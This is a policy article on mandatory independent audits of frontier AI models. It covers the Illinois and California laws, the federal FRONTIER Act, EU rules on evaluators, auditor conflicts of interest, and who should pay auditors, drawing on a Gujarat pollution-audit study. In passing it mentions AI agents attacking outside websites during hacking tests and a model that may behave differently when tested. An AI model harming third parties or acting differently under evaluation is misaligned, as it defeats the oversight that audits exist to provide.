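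The audit requirement may also expose the Illinois law to a federal challenge. The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation with AI companies and opposes state laws that regulate them. In July, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws, but thought the yearly audit might put the Illinois law at greater risk. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules if that standard is at least as strict and includes independent audits. The equivalent provisions in California and New York cover only incident reporting.

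### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains audits that might meet this condition. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House as H.R. 9925, and it would set up two separate checks. The first copies much of the Illinois audit. It would apply to frontier developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the company has followed its own framework, but with broader access than in Illinois. The bill gives the auditor timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. An auditor could therefore insist on interviews, and would have a better argument than in Illinois for testing the model.

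The second check, in section 5 of the bill, applies only to very large frontier developers, which had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO would continuously assess whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate. In the hacking example, an IVO could tell the company that nine days of testing is too short, even if the company had promised only nine days in its framework.

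Under the bill, the IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths a year. If the model also speeds up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year, the model passes on this simple count. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths rise to 100 a year and the model fails. An estimate of such a rare event can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The bill leaves the methods largely to the IVOs, which must submit them to the department for approval when they apply for a licence.

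The access terms are stronger than those in Illinois. The company must give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The company may impose confidentiality and security rules, but they must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on all note-taking would be hard to defend under that standard. If the company limits the assessment in any material way, the IVO must say so in its report. Refusing access is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continues.

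The bill still does not list the forms of access an IVO can demand. "Systems" presumably includes the model, but the access clause does not mention weights, internal activity or versions without safeguards. An IVO that wants to train probes on the hacking model's internal activity would have to show that this is "reasonably necessary" for its assessment. It would have a good case if it suspected the model behaved differently during tests, since the model's answers alone might not reveal this.

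At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any problems. The IVO has seven days to say whether the response is adequate, and the company must forward this opinion to the department. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

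The public would get a redacted copy and a summary of each regular report within 30 days. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, could ask the department to review a redaction they consider too broad. The department and the US Attorney General could demand the full report and the evidence behind it. The Illinois Act gives state officials no comparable procedure for challenging redactions.

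The bill makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed, even if its work was careless. The exception is when someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may persuade more organisations to become IVOs, since one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt a small auditor. It also leaves the licence as the main way to discipline IVOs. The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the company failed to fix it.

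Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, when Newsom was still criticising the lack of federal AI rules. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### California's proposals for licensed auditors

California may return to the requirement it dropped in 2025. In September 2026, after AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking abilities, Newsom asked another group of experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws. Their advice went into *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the California Government Operations Agency that Newsom presented on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main proposal is that the state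 set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy their models.

Testing throughout development would let auditors examine the test environment itself and find out, for example, whether an agent inside it can reach the internet. The attacks on outside websites happened during tests, so a check just before a model goes on sale could have come too late to prevent them. An auditor who arrives a week before release can still advise against it, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for months.

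Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and assess models continuously, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), which draws on the Anadolu news agency. They would have "sufficient access" to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. Officials could then read the kind of passages that a developer in Illinois can black out. They would need those passages to decide whether to issue an emergency order to shut down a model, another power that the report recommends.

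The phrase "sufficient access" could cause the same arguments as "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. A law based on the report would work better if it said who settles such disagreements, as Article 92 of the EU's AI Act does. The FRONTIER Act's rule that an IVO must report any material limits on its access would also help, because regulators could then see what the auditor couldn't check.

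California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The report also suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies. The state already has two laws on who may audit, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

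The recommendations are not binding. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry them out, and any that pass next year will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

### Is it too early to require audits?

Industry groups object that mandatory audits come too early, before the field has agreed on standards or has enough qualified auditors. The laws give this objection some support. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for financial statements but largely not for AI safety. California's law to establish standards for verification organizations dates only from September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of such standards that same month. A premature audit could also do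 harm if an inexperienced firm finds that a company has complied with its own lenient framework and customers take this as proof that the model is safe.

Supporters can reply that the laws allow time for preparation. MultiState notes that Illinois's timetable leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The FRONTIER Act goes further, since its requirement to retain an IVO cannot take effect until the department has licensed one with room for a client, and may take effect up to a year after that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent. A firm date also gives new auditors a reason to hire staff, as the think tank interface argued about the EU's Code.

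SB 53's drafters had to give up its audits, even though these would not have started until more than four years after the bill passed. This suggests that more time would not satisfy every opponent. Waiting also has drawbacks, since developers are releasing more capable models in the meantime and auditors learn much of their trade by doing audits.

The objection has less force against the Illinois audit than against section 5 of the FRONTIER Act. An auditor can use ordinary methods, such as comparing dated records and interviewing testers, to find out whether a company tested a model for the three weeks it promised. Deciding whether three weeks was enough, or whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of disaster, depends on the science of AI risk, which is still immature. Lawmakers could reasonably require compliance audits now and introduce audits of these judgments more gradually.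 But compliance audits alone would let developers write undemanding frameworks, so they cannot replace standards set by someone else.

### Britain, South Korea and China

The main AI rules in Britain, South Korea and China give independent auditors no right of access, though some give one to the government. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand access. Article 40 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry demand documents from a company it suspects of certain breaches and send officials to inspect its offices and records. Article 19 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in 2023, requires companies to cooperate with official inspections. They must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and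 provide any technical support and data the inspectors need. To examine a model in either country, an independent laboratory would need the developer's consent or an assignment from the authorities. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio, but such a statement does not oblige developers to give evaluators access.

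## Who may act as an auditor?

California is the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to Mondaq, and auditors don't have to register there until 2029. The EU's rules are stricter but apply to fewer audits. Member states approve notified bodies in advance, and the European Commission chooses its own experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Industry groups and standards organisations have also written voluntary rules for auditors. All of these rules require some independence from the developer, but they cover different conflicts of interest, and some require little evidence that the auditor is competent.

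### How an organisation becomes a notified body

A testing company that wants to certify a stadium's face-recognition system must first become a notified body. Under Articles 28 to 31 of the EU AI Act, it applies to the notifying authority in the EU country where it is established and describes the kinds of AI system it wants to assess. The authority may have the national accreditation body, which already vets laboratories and certifiers in other fields, assess the applicant. An applicant with an accreditation certificate can submit it as evidence that it meets the requirements. An applicant without one must document how it meets each requirement.

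If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the designation is justified. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

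A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. A firm that helps companies build face-recognition systems therefore can't certify such systems, even for companies it hasn't helped.

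The body must also have enough permanent technical, legal and scientific staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI system and data. It may subcontract some tasks, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work.

These requirements mostly concern the organisation. Article 31 sets no waiting period for individual assessors, so it does not expressly bar an engineer who left the face-recognition company last month from assessing its product. The body must have procedures to protect its impartiality, but it writes them itself, though they ought to rule out such an obvious conflict of interest.

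### How the Commission picks its experts

Articles 3 and 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out how the European Commission chooses outside experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. Normally the Commission publishes a call for expressions of interest that lists the selection criteria. It may use the responses to set up a standing list and appoint experts from it without another competition, which would save time if a model with dangerous hacking abilities were already on sale. It may also appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedures.

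To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer. It also considers the expert's contracts with any developer, including the one under evaluation, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation, and any previous work for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The Commission also checks their security arrangements.

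The regulation requires the Commission to take these ties into account, but does not make any of them disqualifying. Someone who gave the developer two days of paid advice 11 months ago could still be appointed. This flexibility is useful in a small field, but an outsider can't predict which ties the Commission will tolerate.

A developer that considers an expert unqualified or biased can send the Commission "reasoned observations", but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations prove the point "manifestly and unequivocally". That makes it hard for a developer to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another. The Commission may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence. Article 3 gives only developers the right to comment, so a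 consumer group has no equivalent right to object that an expert is too friendly to the developer.

### Registration in California

California Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

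An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its safety framework under SB 53 would presumably have to register. A laboratory that only tests whether the developer's model can break into computer networks might not, because it measures the model's abilities, not whether the company's controls comply with the law. Many of the evaluators who now test frontier models could therefore remain unregistered.

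To register, an auditor only has to pay a fee, list any accreditations it holds and the California laws under which it conducts audits, describe its services in up to 500 words, and supply a standard operating procedure. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's skills first, and the public registry must state that registration is not an endorsement.

AB 1405 relies more on rules about how registered auditors behave:

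- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
- It may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
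- Nobody working on the audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while it is under way.
- The people on the team must have the necessary skills between them.

An earlier version of the bill also would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply as soon as their part in the audit is over, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer still has a reason to be lenient.

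The auditor's report must describe the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. Where appropriate, it must suggest how to fix each deficiency. It must also disclose any material gaps in the auditor's access, a disclosure the Illinois law does not expressly require.

Licensed accountants must register like everyone else, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and on the contents of reports if they follow their profession's own standards. Their reports must still address the subjects the law requires. The state's accountancy board, which already disciplines accountants, investigates complaints against them. The exemption makes sense for independence, where accountants have far more experience than AI evaluators. It is riskier for competence, because the professional standards require accountants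 to be competent for the work they accept, but those standards were written largely with other subjects in mind. An accountant who is excellent at tracing approvals through a company's records may not know how to test a safety filter.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the law protects the auditor's employees who do so. The agency can remove an offender from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

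### California's higher tier

The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will call them IVOs, as the FRONTIER Act does. An applicant must show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, which gives the agency more to judge than a 500-word description.

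The agency still has to write the criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must consider conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses. After its first year, an IVO must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

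Working groups will advise on the criteria, and the law requires them to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, but their employers would benefit from undemanding auditors. Including engineers from competing companies may help, since a company has little reason to protect a rival's weaknesses. However, all the companies may share an interest in cheap audits.

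SB 813 gives developers only a modest incentive to have an audit. In a lawsuit claiming that a model caused harm, the court must treat an audit done to one of the agency's standards as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Earlier versions of the bill offered a much stronger incentive. At first, certification by a state-approved body would have been an affirmative defence, which could have defeated a claim for injury or damage. Under a later version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

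Suppose criminals use the hacking model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. Under the final law, the developer can cite its audit as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight to give it. Mondaq suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but considers the exact meaning unclear. The hospital could presumably also use the audit if the auditor had warned about the weakness and the developer had ignored the warning.

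Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward some of the deadlines. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to open the registry by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. It does not change the date when registration becomes compulsory. The order also called for expert recommendations, which the agency published in November. These recommendations would give IVOs far more work than SB 813 does.

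### What the private standards check

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets out what organisations that certify AI management systems must know about AI and how they should plan their audits. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how a company uses or develops AI. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out what the system should contain.

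It builds on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. A person who has advised a client on its management system may not audit that client for two years afterward.

This is a sensible way to choose someone to check whether the hiring vendor has and follows a procedure for testing its software for bias, but a poor way to choose someone to evaluate the hacking model. A certifier can be fully qualified under ISO/IEC 42006 without ever having tried to get a model to hack into a system, and the certificate it issues covers the company's management system, not the safety of a particular model.

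AEF-1 is aimed more directly at people who test models. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, wrote it as a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Transluce, an AI research non-profit, have used it. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), AEF-1 bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers details such as whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

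Bak-Coleman argues that this leaves large gaps, because the question covers only current work. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist recorded "No". Another researcher joined METR after leaving OpenAI and was credited on a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the checklist did not show the earlier job. Many academic rules cover a longer period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

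The criticism of the checklist is fair, but an honest evaluator could read AEF-1's general duty to disclose as covering job talks. METR seems to have read it that way, since Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report. A specific question works better than a general duty with evaluators who would rather not mention something, because they must either answer truthfully or lie.

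Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the role because of it. The public announcements do not suggest that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

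The same person could pass one set of rules and fail another:

| Situation | Commission's experts | AB 1405 | AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator is negotiating for a job with the developer | No specific ban, but the expert must declare interests | Barred | No specific question |
| An evaluator left the developer six months ago | The Commission weighs the tie | Barred if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit | No specific question |
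| An evaluator left the developer three years ago | Outside the minimum 12 months, but the Commission may look further back | No specific ban | No specific question |
| A rival developer owns part of the evaluator | The Commission weighs the tie | Barred if it would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | Disclosure, but no express ban |

AB 1405 is clearest about individuals, and the EU's rules for notified bodies are clearest about competitors. Regulators could combine the two fairly easily.

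### Few experts and many ties

Strict rules would do little harm if many unconnected experts were available. Evaluation guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio call for expertise in areas including privacy, mental health, cybersecurity and physical safety, and for auditors who can examine the incentives inside a company. Few organisations have all of these skills. An evaluator of the hacking model must be able to tell whether it failed because it can't break into a network or because the test was badly designed, and a frontier developer is one of the best places to learn that.

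The people who write the standards also form a small circle. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has at least eight authors who also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators in September 2026. One of them, Conrad Stosz, chairs the Forum and, according to NPR, is also head of governance at Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many of the Forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These connections mean that evaluators are largely writing the rules for judging their own independence, but do not show that anyone has softened a finding.

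Suppose 200 people can properly test the hacking model, and 25 of them have worked for its developer in the past year and 80 in the past four years. Excluding anyone who worked there in the past 12 months would leave 175 people, and extending the period to 48 months would leave 120. If the developer also refuses anyone who works with a competitor, the number could fall much further. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Each rule may be reasonable, but together they could leave a developer with hardly anyone to hire.

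Holding shares in an AI company is a more serious conflict of interest for an auditor's staff than having worked there. Loyalty to a former employer may fade, but a former employee who still holds shares gains or loses money when an audit changes what investors think of the company. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which can be hard to sell while a company is private. A waiting period doesn't remove this conflict, so the auditor would have to keep the shareholder off the team or require them to sell first.

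Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have both deep expertise and strong safeguards for their independence. The open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is more specific. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked frontier developers to:

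- use evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings
- bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
- let evaluators be open about their methods, access and findings, with only limited redactions
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding
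- give them the same access as highly privileged employees

The first condition is stricter than the part of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman criticises, because it rules out ownership by any frontier company, including a competitor. But it might not rule out a minority stake such as Anthropic's in Goodfire. The letter's specific minimums apply to organisations. For individual evaluators who own shares in the developer or recently worked there, the letter asks only that they "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, without specifying which conflicts should disqualify someone.

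Using several organisations would help when no single auditor has all the necessary skills or is free of ties to AI developers. A cybersecurity laboratory could test the hacking model while an accountancy firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures. If the two laboratories best able to test the model each had ties to a different developer, the company could hire both and publish any disagreement between them.

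Experts with conflicts of interest could contribute to an audit without deciding its results. Bak-Coleman describes a precedent in medicine: American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules let a panel member with a relevant tie to a company join the discussion but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Similarly, a former OpenAI engineer might explain to an AI auditor how a safety filter works and suggest ways to attack it. Colleagues without ties to the company would then choose the tests, run them and write the conclusions. This would work only if those colleagues knew enough to notice when the engineer was steering them away from something.

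## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Conflict-of-interest rules can keep a developer's former engineers off an audit team, but the auditor may still want the developer to hire it again. The AI companies that pledged in September 2026 to work with outside evaluators did not settle who would fund the evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

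In the four main arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, a regulator appoints one, the state assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund, or charities support auditors who charge no fee. The best evidence that the arrangement matters comes from pollution audits in India, where false reports fell by about 80% after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their auditors and began rechecking the auditors' work.

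### The four arrangements in AI

Most AI laws and bills that require an outside audit leave the developer to hire the auditor. Large frontier developers in Illinois will hire their own auditors from 2028, and a company that sells face-recognition systems to stadiums in Europe picks its own notified body. The FRONTIER Act would limit the choice to licensed organisations, but AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still select and pay the one that judges them. This arrangement makes the company that creates the risk pay for the audit, and lets it look for an auditor who understands its kind of model or for one who is lenient.

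The European Commission uses the second arrangement for evaluations under Article 92, so the developer can't pick a friendlier expert. The regulator needs a budget for this and staff who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license the auditors and would have given it $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

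California may move towards the third arrangement. The state's November 2026 report recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, according to CalMatters. Companies would apparently still pay the auditors' fees, because the report also suggests a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. An auditor assigned this way would not have to win the developer's business, but it might still have disputes with the developer over fees.

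A common fund would prevent that. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. OpenAI's plan would instead have each developer hire its own auditor, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* by Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers.

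METR is the best-known example of the fourth arrangement. It relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, although they have given it computing credits. But charitable money is limited and can also come with ties to the AI industry. When it launched, AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for audits of frontier models, had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. That target is at most 2.6% of a year's revenue for any company the Illinois law covers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies among AVERI's donors.

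An auditor that gives up fees is still not fully independent, because it needs the developer to grant it access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator who wrote AB 1405, has heard much the same from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying as a result. Neither gave an example of a finding that an auditor had softened. But if a METR employee feels this pressure, changing who pays will not remove it unless someone other than the developer also decides who gets access.

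### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, which they buy from a private firm. A firm may audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify firms for inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

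Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
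- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges secretly rechecked a sample of these factories too, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

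| | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee in the first year | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |

Here "just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit for dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the factories reported that 93% of the dust readings were within the limit, but 59% of the rechecked readings were above it.

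Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories it had been assigned. The difference between the systems was therefore not simply due to the researchers attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories with assigned auditors also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the drop, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This result is less certain than the one on false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think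 the extreme readings were genuine.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Assigned auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this change helped by itself, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The easiest features to copy from Gujarat are the assigned auditor and the flat fee. The fee must cover the work, since an AI auditor that underbids to win a contract will have to run fewer tests. Vetting an auditor's character or qualifications once, at registration, would not have separated honest firms from dishonest ones in Gujarat, because the same firm was often honest under one system and dishonest under the other.

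The central pool held money the researchers had raised for the study. A permanent scheme for AI would need another source, such as a levy on developers proportional to their revenue. A developer that disliked a finding could not then withhold the auditor's fee, though it could still lobby lawmakers to cut the levy.

Random assignment is harder to copy because only a few organisations can test a frontier model properly, whereas 42 audit firms served the factories in the trial's first year. A draw among all AI auditors might assign a biology laboratory to test a model's hacking ability. The state could instead draw from a shortlist of organisations qualified for each job, but with so few candidates, the same auditor and developer would soon be paired again.

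Rechecking an audit raises the hardest scientific problem. Two teams that measure emissions from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. Two AI auditors could also repeat a fixed test, such as counting how many harmful requests a filter blocks, if the developer keeps that version of the model available. But they might honestly disagree about whether the model can break into a hospital's network, because the more skilful team will get the model to do more. A second team would also need the same access as the first, which adds to the cost and to the risk of a leak.

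Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative in which the overseer secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. An AI regulator could hide a known flaw in a test model and see which auditors find it. This would show which auditors are competent, but one who passes might still be lenient with a real client.

The cleaner factories had a reason to respond to honest audits because Gujarat's regulator punishes polluters. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits. An accurate AI audit would have less effect if developers faced no consequences for failing it.

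Gujarat's auditors were also making up numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. An AI evaluator can favor a client in other ways, such as leaving out a test or describing a worrying result mildly. The 80% fall in false reports therefore can't be used as a forecast for AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. It is still reasonable to expect some effect in the same direction, because an AI auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a similar incentive to please it.

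### Licensed verifiers and the lesson of 2008

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants a market of competing verifiers that the government licenses. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, helped develop the idea. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. A law that required and rewarded outside verification would give engineers and security researchers a reason to build careers elsewhere. Insurers could then use the verifiers' findings to price AI risks.

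The best argument for a market in auditing is that somebody has to pay for better testing methods, and a government that wrote every test itself would struggle to keep up with the models. Under Hadfield and Freedman's proposal in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, the state would make the political decision about what counts as safe enough, and verifiers would compete for licences by showing that their methods were adequate.

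The policy analyst Keller Scholl expects verifiers to compete on leniency instead. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares them to credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. If one agency would not give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to another, a practice called "rating shopping". WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* reports that Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, later testified that this practice and the payment model deserved much of the blame. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

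Government recognition made the problem worse. By the end of the twentieth century, regulators had written ratings into hundreds of rules, so that many institutions could buy a bond only if it had the right grade. Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* explains that this made a rating especially valuable to the bond's seller. An AI certificate could become similarly valuable to developers if it protected them in court. A bill in Ohio contains such a protection, a presumption of reasonable care like the one California dropped from SB 813.

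Freedman and Hadfield's safeguard is a licence that the government could revoke if a verifier lost its independence. Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government approval too, and that any penalties came years later and were never large enough to threaten the firms. Some invented figures help to explain why a distant threat is weak. Suppose a verifier has four clients, each paying $5 million a year. If a strict finding drives one client to a competitor, the verifier loses $5 million. If it is lenient and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $20 million. Counting only one year's revenue, leniency is more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 25%. That chance is probably far lower if only a disaster would expose the verifier.

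Rechecks would raise an auditor's chance of being caught, and state assignment would remove the $5 million loss, because the client could no longer leave. Scholl objects that random assignment, which people also proposed for the rating agencies, would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve AI testing. But assigned auditors can still compete. Gujarat's competed for higher pay by being accurate, and a state could similarly give more audits to the AI verifiers with the best records. Those records would be hard to judge, though, because accuracy is much harder to measure for catastrophic risk than for dust.

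For the most dangerous models, the two sides are closer than their articles suggest. Fathom thinks verification should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, and concedes that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's report, according to the Governor of California. Licensing verifiers is compatible with assigning them to developers, and doing both would answer much of Scholl's criticism. However, officials could abuse the power to assign auditors by sending friendly ones to a favoured company and hostile ones to its rival. Drawing auditors at random from a qualified shortlist would limit this.

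AI Frontiers suggests compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would lose money when something went wrong, so it would have a reason to insist on an honest assessment. That should work well for frequent, moderate losses, such as data stolen by a badly supervised agent. Hadfield and Freedman note that insurers can't price AI risk until the law is clear about who is liable. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so it has less reason to guard against the largest disasters.

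## How are auditors vetted before they are given access?

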